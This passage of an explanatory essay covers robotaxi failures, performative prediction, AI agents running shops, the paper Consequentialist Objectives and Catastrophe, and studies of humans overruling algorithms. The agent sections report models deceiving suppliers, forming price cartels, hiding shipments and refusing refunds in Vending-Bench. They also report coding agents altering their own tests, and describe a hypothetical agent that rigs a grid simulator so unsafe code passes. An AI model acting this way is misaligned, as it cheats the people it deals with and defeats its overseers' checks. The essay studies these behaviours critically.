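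An analysis from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, and that staff might need to move particular cars first. That would be difficult if the system treats each car separately.

None of this shows up in a crash rate, because a car stopped in traffic adds neither crashes nor miles. The rate also leaves out any delay the car causes to an ambulance behind it.

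People had trouble that day too. Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the power cut, and police had to direct traffic at some junctions. But a human driver can see that the whole street is dark and carry on without asking anyone. A power cut, like Meehl's broken leg, is rare but obvious to anyone who is there. Waymo gives no figures for human drivers, so we can't tell from its account whether they or its cars coped better.

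Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts. That should help in the next power cut, but not necessarily in a different emergency. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should demand some proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake might also cut the connection to the staff who help the cars remotely.

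### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin and Atlanta. In the case that led NHTSA to open an investigation, a Waymo drove across the front of a stopped bus, near children getting off.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software has a feature that keeps the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In September 2025, Waymo widely released an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way, and drove on. The feature, which depends on those predictions, had not caused this behaviour before the update.

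All 3,067 cars had the same fault, but their shared software also let Waymo update the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November.

The violations continued after the update. By late January, schools in Austin had recorded 23 and those in Atlanta nine, according to Blad. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, describes a violation from 12 January in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on.

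In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that its cars had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet established why the later incidents happened, and a person was at least partly responsible for the mistake on 12 January.

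People also often break this law. Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning, and Waymo told CBS News that human drivers had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year in Austin. Waymo is confident that its cars do better, but checking this requires knowing how often each group met a stopped bus. If Waymos accounted for one in 1,000 of those meetings, they would commit about ten violations a year at the human rate, and their 23 in half a school year would be much worse. If they accounted for one in 100, they would commit about 100 a year at that rate, and Waymo would be doing better.

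Waymo reported no collisions in the incidents behind its recall, so they do not count towards a crash rate either. These omissions do not invalidate the crash record, however. The 271.3 million miles include the power cut and many of the drives past school buses, and the cars still had far fewer crashes with injuries than the benchmark. A complex system trained on data has therefore done very well in an unstable world, though Waymo has made that world more stable by mapping the roads, choosing the cities and keeping people on call.

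### When people respond to a prediction

Blad reports that Atlanta's school district told its bus drivers to be extra careful when they see a Waymo near a stop. If drivers now wait for the Waymo to pass before putting out the stop arm, violations will fall even if the software stays the same. Data from before the warning would overestimate the number of violations, and data from after it would make the software look better than it is.

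*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes such situations in general terms. A prediction is performative if using it changes the outcomes it is meant to predict. If θ is a model, D(θ) is the set of cases that arise once people are responding to it. The model's performative risk, PR(θ), is its average penalty on D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if, on the cases that its use produces, no other model has a lower average penalty. Retraining on those cases therefore leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's average penalty on the cases that its own use produces. A stable model can be far from optimal.

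Suppose a delivery firm predicts the chance that customers will be home in the morning, and texts them that figure as the chance that a van will come. People who see a higher figure are more likely to stay in. 10% of customers are home when the firm forecasts 0%, and each extra ten points in the forecast adds eight points to that share. The table gives the average Brier score, where lower is better.

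| Forecast | Customers at home | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 30% | 34% | 0.23 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

If the firm first forecasts that 30% of customers will be home, 34% are. It retrains and forecasts 34%, and then about 37% are home. The forecast keeps rising until it reaches 50%, where half the customers are home and the firm has no reason to change it. Each round brings the forecast closer to the share at home but makes the Brier score worse. The only stable forecast in this example has the worst score, because it makes customers as unpredictable as possible.

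The optimal forecasts, 0% and 100%, are unstable. When the firm forecasts 100% and finds 90% at home, retraining moves the forecast to 90%, then 82%, and eventually back to 50%. To stay at an optimal forecast, the firm has to anticipate how customers will respond. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) compares this to a Stackelberg game, an economic model in which a leader moves first, knowing that others will react.

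Whether a stable model is close to optimal depends largely on how strongly people respond. If each extra ten points in the forecast added fewer than five points to the share at home, and a forecast of 50% still matched the outcome, 50% would be both stable and optimal. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model is close to optimal under certain conditions, including a weak enough response. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that in other cases the only stable model has the highest performative risk, and that the gap between it and the optimal model can be arbitrarily large.

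A forecast with low performative risk can still lead to a bad result. Forecasts of 0% and 100% have the same score, but with one the van finds almost nobody in, and with the other most people spend their morning waiting for it. Maximising accuracy would not favour either forecast, but it would favour making people more predictable. Engagement ranking raises a similar concern, since it may change what people post and whom they follow.

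Human forecasts can be performative too. If a dispatcher phones customers to say that the van will probably come before noon, some of them will stay in. The dispatcher may never find out how many would have been home without the call.

A firm can measure the response by sending different forecasts to randomly chosen customers and recording who is home. Old data cannot show how customers respond to the new forecasts, so it cannot replace this experiment. But a small trial can mislead when people affect one another. A navigation app that sends 50 drivers down a quiet side street may save each of them five minutes. Sending 5,000 would congest the street, so the small trial would overstate the time saved.

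## AI agents that choose their own methods

A navigation app can only choose among routes, but an AI agent with a goal, an email account and money to spend can choose whom to deal with, what to tell them and whether to keep its promises. The people who set the goal may not have thought about most of these choices, so the objective often doesn't account for them. Since 2025, two AI companies have studied such agents by letting language models run small shops.

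### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, had Anthropic's Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Under its instructions, Claude owned a vending machine, had to make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). The Decoder reports that the agent, nicknamed Claudius, had web search, email, a way to take notes and a chat channel for customers. It decided what to sell and what to charge.

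Claudius lost money, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value. Claudius earned too little because it was too obliging, and The Decoder sees this as a common problem with agents that have no strict guidelines.

In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent software for keeping track of customers, and added machines in New York and London. Loss-making weeks became rare, according to Anthropic, but people could still manipulate the agent, and it made legal errors. In December 2025 a version at the *Wall Street Journal* started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, as Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* recounts. It went bankrupt after reporters manipulated it into giving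 away all its stock. Most customers would not try to break the agent as the reporters did, but a few who did could bankrupt a shop that is this easy to manipulate.

In 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a real shop to run in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna, which runs on Claude, received $100,000, a company credit card and two human employees. The rent alone is $90,000 a year. By September the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Shops run by people also fail, so the losses would be more informative if compared with those of a human manager with the same lease and budget.

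### A simulated year of selling snacks

Testing agents in real shops is slow, and each shop provides only one result. Andon Labs therefore also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench. Petersson (2025) found that some models made a profit in most runs of the first version, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops of irrelevant messages. They did not tend to break down when their working memory filled up, so a lack of memory was probably not the cause.

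In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current and harder version, an agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as possible. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agent is told it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. In a variant called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another.

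Claude models given this objective behaved very differently from Claudius. Futurism reports that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel with its rivals that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results from September. The table gives average balances from five or six solo runs, while the conduct described includes behaviour in the Arena.

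| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | invented supplier quotes, joined or proposed price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
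| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | quoted real prices |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one case, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a can of soda and had asked to pay $1.00, but the supplier refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

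That lie raised the agent's score, but the table doesn't show that dishonesty generally increases earnings. The highest earner, GPT-6 Astra, was honest, though it may be a better trader than the others and might have earned even more by lying. Opus 5.5's refusal to join cartels can't explain why it earned less than Opus 5, because these balances come from solo runs, where there was nobody to collude with.

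The simulation may also make bad conduct more profitable than it would be in a real shop. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price among the things that affect sales, but not how the agent has treated its customers. If customers' goodwill doesn't affect sales, refunds only lose the agent money, whereas a real shopkeeper who refused them would lose regular customers.

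TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* cautions that a simulation can't prove how a model would behave in a live business. A model might treat the test as a game in which bluffing harms nobody. Human buyers also bluff about rival quotes, and none of the balances in the table comes from a person, so these results are weak evidence of whether an agent trades more or less honestly than a human.

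### Objectives that score only the outcome

An objective that counts only the final balance is what Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call a consequentialist objective. It scores what happens, regardless of how the agent brought it about. The alternative is to score the agent's actions directly, as developers do when they train a model to imitate people. Scoring outcomes is attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but it also leaves the agent free to use methods the designer would have ruled out.

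Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe using two baselines, which they illustrate with a humanoid robot. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot maximising a randomly chosen objective would rearrange the world to suit that objective, and the result would probably be terrible for people. A catastrophe is any result whose true value falls below a threshold somewhere between the values of these two outcomes. The term therefore includes losses less severe than the end of civilisation, if they leave people far enough below where an untrained agent would leave them.

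Their practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its objective is based on the number of power cuts and whether the software passes regular simulation tests. Most power cuts happen because safety systems shut equipment down when a sensor reading exceeds a limit. The agent therefore raises the limits and changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. This reduces the number of small power cuts but creates a serious risk of a huge one. An incompetent agent would be unlikely to do this much harm, since nobody would accept its code.

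Once somebody had noticed the problem, the designer could forbid changes to the safety limits. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually fix any particular failure this way, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They try to show this by calculating how much information a safe objective must contain.

### How much information a safe objective needs

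In the simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let b be the share of outcomes that are safe, v the chance of a safe result that the designer requires, and p the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. The objective must then carry at least this many bits of information about what the designer wants:

(1/p) × [v × log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) × log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

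A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The expression in square brackets measures how much information it takes to do better than picking an outcome blindly. The factor 1/p accounts for safe outcomes that the agent cannot reach. If the agent can reach only one outcome in a million, the objective must in effect identify about a million safe outcomes for one of them to be likely to be reachable.

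Suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe and the designer requires a 50% chance of a safe result. The expression in brackets is then 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or just under 300 kilobytes. Requiring a 99% chance of a safe result raises the minimum to only about 6.5 million bits, or 0.8 megabytes, which is smaller than many phone photos.

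But information about what people want is harder to collect than a photo. A person's choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so 2.3 million bits would take at least 2.3 million choices, about eight times as many as Aouad and colleagues used in their largest reward-model experiments. That would be expensive, but a large AI developer could probably afford it. The formula gives only a minimum, and the amount actually needed may be much greater.

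Marklund and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the amount is prohibitive. In their coding example, an outcome is a record of everything the agent will observe, which they say might take terabytes to specify. Multiplying this by the millions or billions of outcomes needed gives an impossible total. But the expression in brackets depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. If half of all outcomes were safe, finding one would take about one bit, however long its full description.

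The table shows how the minimum grows as safe outcomes become rarer, with v at 50% and p at one in a million.

| Share of outcomes that are safe | Bits in brackets | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 0.3 megabytes |
| 1 in a billion | 14 | 1.7 megabytes |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 165 | 21 megabytes |
| 1 in a number with nearly five trillion digits | 8 trillion | a million terabytes |

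Only the last row matches the scale in Marklund and colleagues' argument. If each outcome were a one-terabyte record, safe outcomes could not be that rare, because there would not be enough possible records. Even if only one record were safe, the expression in brackets would come to half a terabyte. The total could also become enormous if p were far smaller than one in a billion. That is plausible for an exact terabyte-long record, but their example does not use such figures.

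Safe outcomes might still be extremely rare among all conceivable records, because most possible recordings of a power grid are random noise, just as most possible strings of letters are gibberish. But nobody would need to reject those recordings one at a time, which raises doubts about another assumption behind the formula.

### Whether values carry over between outcomes

The formula assumes that learning whether one outcome is safe reveals nothing about any other, a limitation Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. To see how much this matters, suppose a delivery round has 148 stops, each stop can end in ten ways, two of them acceptable, and the round is safe only if every stop ends acceptably. Fewer than one in 10¹⁰³ possible rounds is then safe. With v and p as before, the formula gives a minimum of about 171 million bits, or 21 megabytes.

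But a designer can specify the two acceptable endings once, for every stop. There are only 45 ways to pick two endings out of ten, so identifying the right pair takes less than six bits. The formula's figure is millions of times larger because it counts every round as a separate moral question.

In a second theorem, Marklund and colleagues allow some generalisation by sorting outcomes into groups. They assume that all outcomes in a group are equally good, but that knowing how good one group is doesn't help predict how good another is. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a given group. They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. In the extreme case, a whole group is no easier to reach than a single outcome.

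At the opposite extreme, each of the 1,000 outcomes in a group independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, so the chance that at least one is possible is about one in 1,000. The minimum in the first example then falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2,300. Real groups are probably somewhere in between. People's values also carry over between groups, since anyone who objects to a blackout in one city will usually object to it in another.

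These objections weaken the claim that a safe objective must be impossibly long. But a short one may still be unsafe, because an agent can generalise wrongly, as reward models do when they overrate long answers.

### What limited optimisation can guarantee

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the objective can carry, some objective within that limit lets an agent do better on average than one that knows nothing, provided the agent does not optimise it too hard. The result requires the mild assumption that some plans that look equally good beforehand are in fact better than others. The model limits optimisation by penalising the agent for departing from an equal chance of choosing each of these plans.

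In an invented example, 1,000 plans look equally good in advance. 500 have a true value of 0.6, 499 have a true value of 0.8, and one is a disaster with a true value of 0. The objective scores them 0, 1 and 3 respectively, so it ranks the ordinary plans correctly but puts the disaster first. In the model, the chance of choosing a plan is proportional to e^(λ × score), where λ is the optimisation pressure.

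| Optimisation pressure (λ) | Average true value | Chance of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 98% |

A little optimisation helps here, but a lot is ruinous. Even at the best setting in the table, which raises the average by 0.04, the disaster becomes about ten times as likely. Goldilocks' Law concerns only the average, so it doesn't ensure that limited optimisation is safe. Under the law, a suitable objective and level of pressure exist, but a designer would still have to find them.

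All these results assume that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its surroundings. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could do better by asking about outcomes it is unsure of and updating its objective. They also say that the theory may not directly describe today's models. Developers usually stop training early and then freeze the model, and the frozen model does not explicitly maximise anything when people use it. It is an open question whether such a model still behaves as if it were maximising something.

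### Constraints that nobody stated

A language model learns what people want from its training text as well as from its instructions. That text includes a great deal about contracts, refunds and price-fixing, so the model may not need a list of forbidden crimes, just as a new shop manager doesn't. In Marklund and colleagues' terms, the text could supply far more than 300 kilobytes of information about people's values. However, this information makes the agent safer only if it affects the agent's actions.

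Vending-Bench provides some evidence that models can infer constraints their instructions don't state. Opus 5.5 repeatedly rejected collusion, and GPT-6 Astra never lied, although their instructions made the bank balance the only measure of success. But models did not always follow the rules they knew. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. It had no reason to hide them unless it expected the supplier to object, so it had probably inferred the constraint and decided to get round it. Models can also respect one rule and break another, as Opus 5.5 did when it refused to fix prices but lied about what it was paying.

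Agents behave similarly in software work. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini in which coding agents changed the tests meant to check their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed this test, but Andon Labs also found that GPT-6 Astra behaved well in a quite different setting.

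Good behaviour in one model does not reliably carry over to the next. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined some price cartels but no longer showed the deception of Opus 4.6 and 4.7. It also earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the deception returned in Claude Fable 5, which planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so that it could control the rival's prices. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs.

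Training for reward could plausibly weaken a model's respect for unstated constraints. If a shortcut raises the score and the developer's checks miss it, training will make that shortcut more common. But developers can also penalise bad conduct, and GPT-6 Astra's results suggest a model can be both highly trained and well behaved. Comparing successive models cannot show whether reward training weakens this respect, because developers change the data, the rewards and much else between versions. A better test would compare copies of one model on the same tasks before and after reward training, with some copies rewarded only for profit.

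Andon Labs could also test whether the agents lied because they assumed their instructions allowed it. It could tell half the agents to deal honestly with suppliers and customers, and give the other half the usual prompt. If the first group stopped lying, the agents had probably made that assumption, and adding one sentence to the prompt would fix much of the problem. If the first group kept lying, an explicit instruction would not be enough.

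## Whether human oversight improves the decision

Letting a person overrule a data-driven system is a common safeguard, and many courts and hospitals require it. The person may know things the system doesn't, or may bring back the noise that the system was supposed to remove. Meehl wanted somebody to count how often experts are right when they overrule a formula, and three economists have done something close to this for bail judges.

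### Judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received risk scores for missing court and for being arrested again, along with a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

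A judge might override the algorithm because they disagree with it about who is risky, or because they accept more or less risk than its designers did. Only the first kind of override tests the judge's skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with a hypothetical version of the algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, starting with those it scores as safest. They compared the rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended) among the defendants each would release. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does, but releases more of them, would have the same misconduct rate as the hypothetical version.

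This comparison has a selective labels problem: the algorithm would release some people whom the judge jailed, and nobody can observe whether they would have misbehaved. But defendants are assigned to judges almost at random, and some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate for that group against the misconduct rate of those released, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gives an estimate of how often the whole group would misbehave if released. They repeated this for different risk scores to estimate how the algorithm would do at each judge's release rate.

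On average, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's, an increase of about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and the journal version of their paper reports the same split. They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random. That figure is much less certain, and the data are compatible with anything from about 40% to nearly all judges.

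Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups to find out what the better ones did differently. The better group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and the other group's was 3.5 points above it. The division is rough, since the better group included any judge with more than a one-in-ten chance of beating the algorithm. But luck doesn't seem to explain the differences between judges, because those who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second.

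The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the facts in its formula in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues modelled each group's decisions from those facts, as Goldberg had done with his psychologists. The weaker judges did worse than their model, as most of Goldberg's psychologists had, but the better judges did better than theirs, which suggests that they had useful private information.

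In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones reported giving more weight to defendants' mental health, drug or alcohol problems and finances, and less to race. They were also more likely to order treatment or supervision, and less likely to set cash bail. The weaker judges were harsher on people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicts risk well. They also overreacted to recent events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

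Letting only the better judges overrule the algorithm would require identifying them, but Angelova and colleagues say their estimates are generally too imprecise to show reliably how well each judge performs. Years of experience don't help to identify the better judges either, though former police officers were less likely to be among them.

### A trial with and without the score

All the judges in that study saw the algorithm's recommendations, so the study can't show whether seeing them helped. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial covered 1,891 first arrests, and the judge saw the score in about half of them. In each case, the judge either set cash bail or released the person without requiring a deposit.

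Randomisation makes it possible to compare judges' errors without knowing how everyone given cash bail would have behaved. The half of cases in which judges see the score and the half in which they don't should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If judges who see the score release five more of these people per 100 cases, they must also set unnecessary bail for five fewer.

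Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the score made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often but did not significantly change the number of errors. They used interim data and present the result as an illustration of their method. It fits the wider evidence, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed, concluding that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. But recommendations can have a large effect in close cases, where Albright found, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%.

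Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that always following the score's recommendation would lead to more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions, and to more errors overall for missed court dates and violent crime. This seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues, whose algorithm did better than most judges.

The two studies measure different things, though. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so only the ranking of defendants mattered. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation including its threshold, which was harsher than the judge's. Without seeing the score, the judge set cash bail in 25.2% of cases, while the score recommended it in 36.5%.

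For violent crime, that difference could be enough to explain the result. About 5% of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime, and suppose the same share would have been if everyone had been released. Even if the score identified all of them, 31.5% of its recommendations would be unnecessary bail. The judge could miss every one of them and still make errors in only 30.2% of cases. A higher threshold might therefore remove much of the score's disadvantage without any improvement in its predictions. (This counts both kinds of error equally. Someone who thinks a violent crime is much worse than unnecessary bail might prefer the harsher threshold.)

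### When a pair beats its better member

Working with an AI system can improve a person's decisions and still give worse results than using the system alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. The pairs tended to do better than either alone when the human was the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. They also did worse on tasks that involved making decisions than on tasks that involved creating something.

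Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out what has to happen for a pair to beat both of its members. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final one. If the doctor never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, the final answers are more accurate than both the doctor's first answers and the AI's exactly when two conditions hold:

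- When the doctor sticks to an answer that the AI disagrees with, the doctor is right more than half the time.
- When the doctor switches to the AI's answer, the AI is right more than half the time.

The final answers differ from the AI's only when the doctor overrules it, so those cases determine whether the pair beats the AI. Whether the pair beats the doctor alone depends on the cases where the doctor changes their first answer. If the AI is more accurate than the doctor to begin with, a pair that beats the AI also beats the doctor.

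Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven sets of results from clinicians working with real or simulated AI systems. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, shows how often clinicians were right when they overruled the AI.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Right when overruling the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
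| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Growths in the bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

Clinician and AI together did better than either alone in three of the seven, the same three in which clinicians were right more than half the time when they overruled the AI. Clinicians sometimes changed an answer that the AI agreed with, especially in the X-ray study, but a more general version of the theorem allows for this.

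In all four failures, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians to begin with. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that people may rely too much on a strong AI and stop correcting it, but their counts show that the clinicians would have done better by deferring to the AI more. In each of the four failures, clinicians overruled the AI at least twice as often as they switched to its answer. In the study of bleeding risk, they rejected correct advice 649 times and accepted wrong advice only 75 times. The first condition is also harder to meet with a more accurate AI, because the AI is right in a larger share of the disagreements.

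### Doctors working with a language model

The clinicians in those studies had to accept or reject an answer, but a language model can also discuss its reasoning. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether such discussion helps. They gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its diagnoses with the doctor's and comment on the differences. In one group the AI gave its opinion first, and in the other the doctor did.

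Doctors scored 75% with their usual reference sources, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance. In an earlier trial with the same cases, access to ordinary GPT-4 had not significantly improved doctors' scores, so the structured discussion in the new trial may have helped. However, this compares two separate trials, and no doctor in the new one was randomly assigned to ordinary GPT-4.

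The AI alone scored 87%. Its lead over the doctors who used it was not statistically significant, but the trial provided no evidence that adding a doctor improved on the AI's performance. Among doctors who gave their own answers first, consulting the AI improved their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered them in 8%.

The doctors also seem to have influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, but 3% of the time when the AI went first. A doctor who takes such agreement as confirmation may not realise that the AI could be repeating their own opinion. Hiding the doctor's answer until the AI has finished would prevent this.

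Everett and colleagues used written cases, so the doctors had no information from examining a patient that GPT-4 lacked. Doctors might add more at the bedside. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and a stronger one would leave them fewer errors to correct.

### Overrides that protect something else

These comparisons mostly score people on the outcome the system was designed to predict. They can therefore show whether people add useful information, but not whether people protect something the outcome leaves out.

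In the earlier road-crossing example, the dispatcher's route took 20 minutes longer than the planner's but spared the driver 12 crossings. A study that recorded only route times would count all such overrides as mistakes, however much the people affected wanted to avoid the crossings.

But other overrides may be mistakes. To tell which are, the firm would have to record crossings as well as minutes, and ideally choose at random the days when the dispatcher could override the planner.

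Besides accuracy, Angelova and colleagues checked racial fairness by comparing the release rates of white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave. They estimated that about a third of judges had smaller racial disparities than the algorithm. Judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to have smaller disparities, so the less accurate judges were probably not giving up accuracy for racial fairness. They might still have had other aims, such as keeping a parent at home, although the law there did not allow judges to consider these.

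The health programme that used predicted cost is a more direct test, because Obermeyer and colleagues also measured patients' health. Doctors in the programme corrected little of the score's racial bias. OpenAI's expert testers did sense that something was off about GPT-4o, but that is a single case, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

It is also hard to tell from behaviour alone whether someone is protecting a value. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written statements were true, using a simulated AI lie detector. When people changed the AI's verdicts, accuracy either fell or stayed the same. They departed from its verdicts most when those verdicts were confident, especially if the verdict was that someone was lying.

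Loconte and colleagues suggest that the social consequences of calling someone a liar may be part of the reason. If so, people gave up some accuracy to avoid accusing someone honest, and scoring them on accuracy treated this as a failure. But people worried about making false accusations should be most reluctant to accept uncertain accusations, and these participants resisted confident ones more. They also resisted partly because they overestimated their own ability to detect lies.

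*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to including a missing value in the measure itself. It uses data from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Utah, with 9,855 first arrests. A conventional risk score predicts only what would happen if the defendant were released. Imai and colleagues also considered what would happen with cash bail, which may prevent a crime, make no difference or even lead to one. This let them count unnecessary bail as a harm and vary its weight. The judges had decided from written files without a hearing, so the analysis could adjust for essentially everything they had seen.

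In Utah, unlike in Wisconsin, the judges were harsher than the score. When they did not see it, they set cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases. When they saw it, this fell to 46.1%. As Imai and colleagues gave more weight to the harm of cash bail, judges did better with the score than without it under a wider range of other assumptions. Anyone who thinks that harm is large would conclude that the risk in Utah came from the judges and that the algorithm's recommendations reduced it.

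However, Imai and colleagues chose these weights to show how much the conclusion depends on them. They did not measure what defendants lost because of cash bail, such as wages or jobs, or ask judges or defendants how much those losses should count.

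## Deciding what to optimise

Imai and colleagues could vary the weight given to the harm of cash bail, but somebody else has to decide what that weight should be. In 2017, Boston's school district had to make similar choices in setting each school's start time. It used an algorithm to search for a timetable, approved the result, and dropped it 16 days later.

### Boston's school start times

One bus can serve several schools if they start at different times. Suppose three schools each need ten buses. If all three start at 8:30, the district needs 30 buses, but if they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, ten may be enough. Letting teenagers start later can therefore mean paying for more buses or making younger children start earlier.

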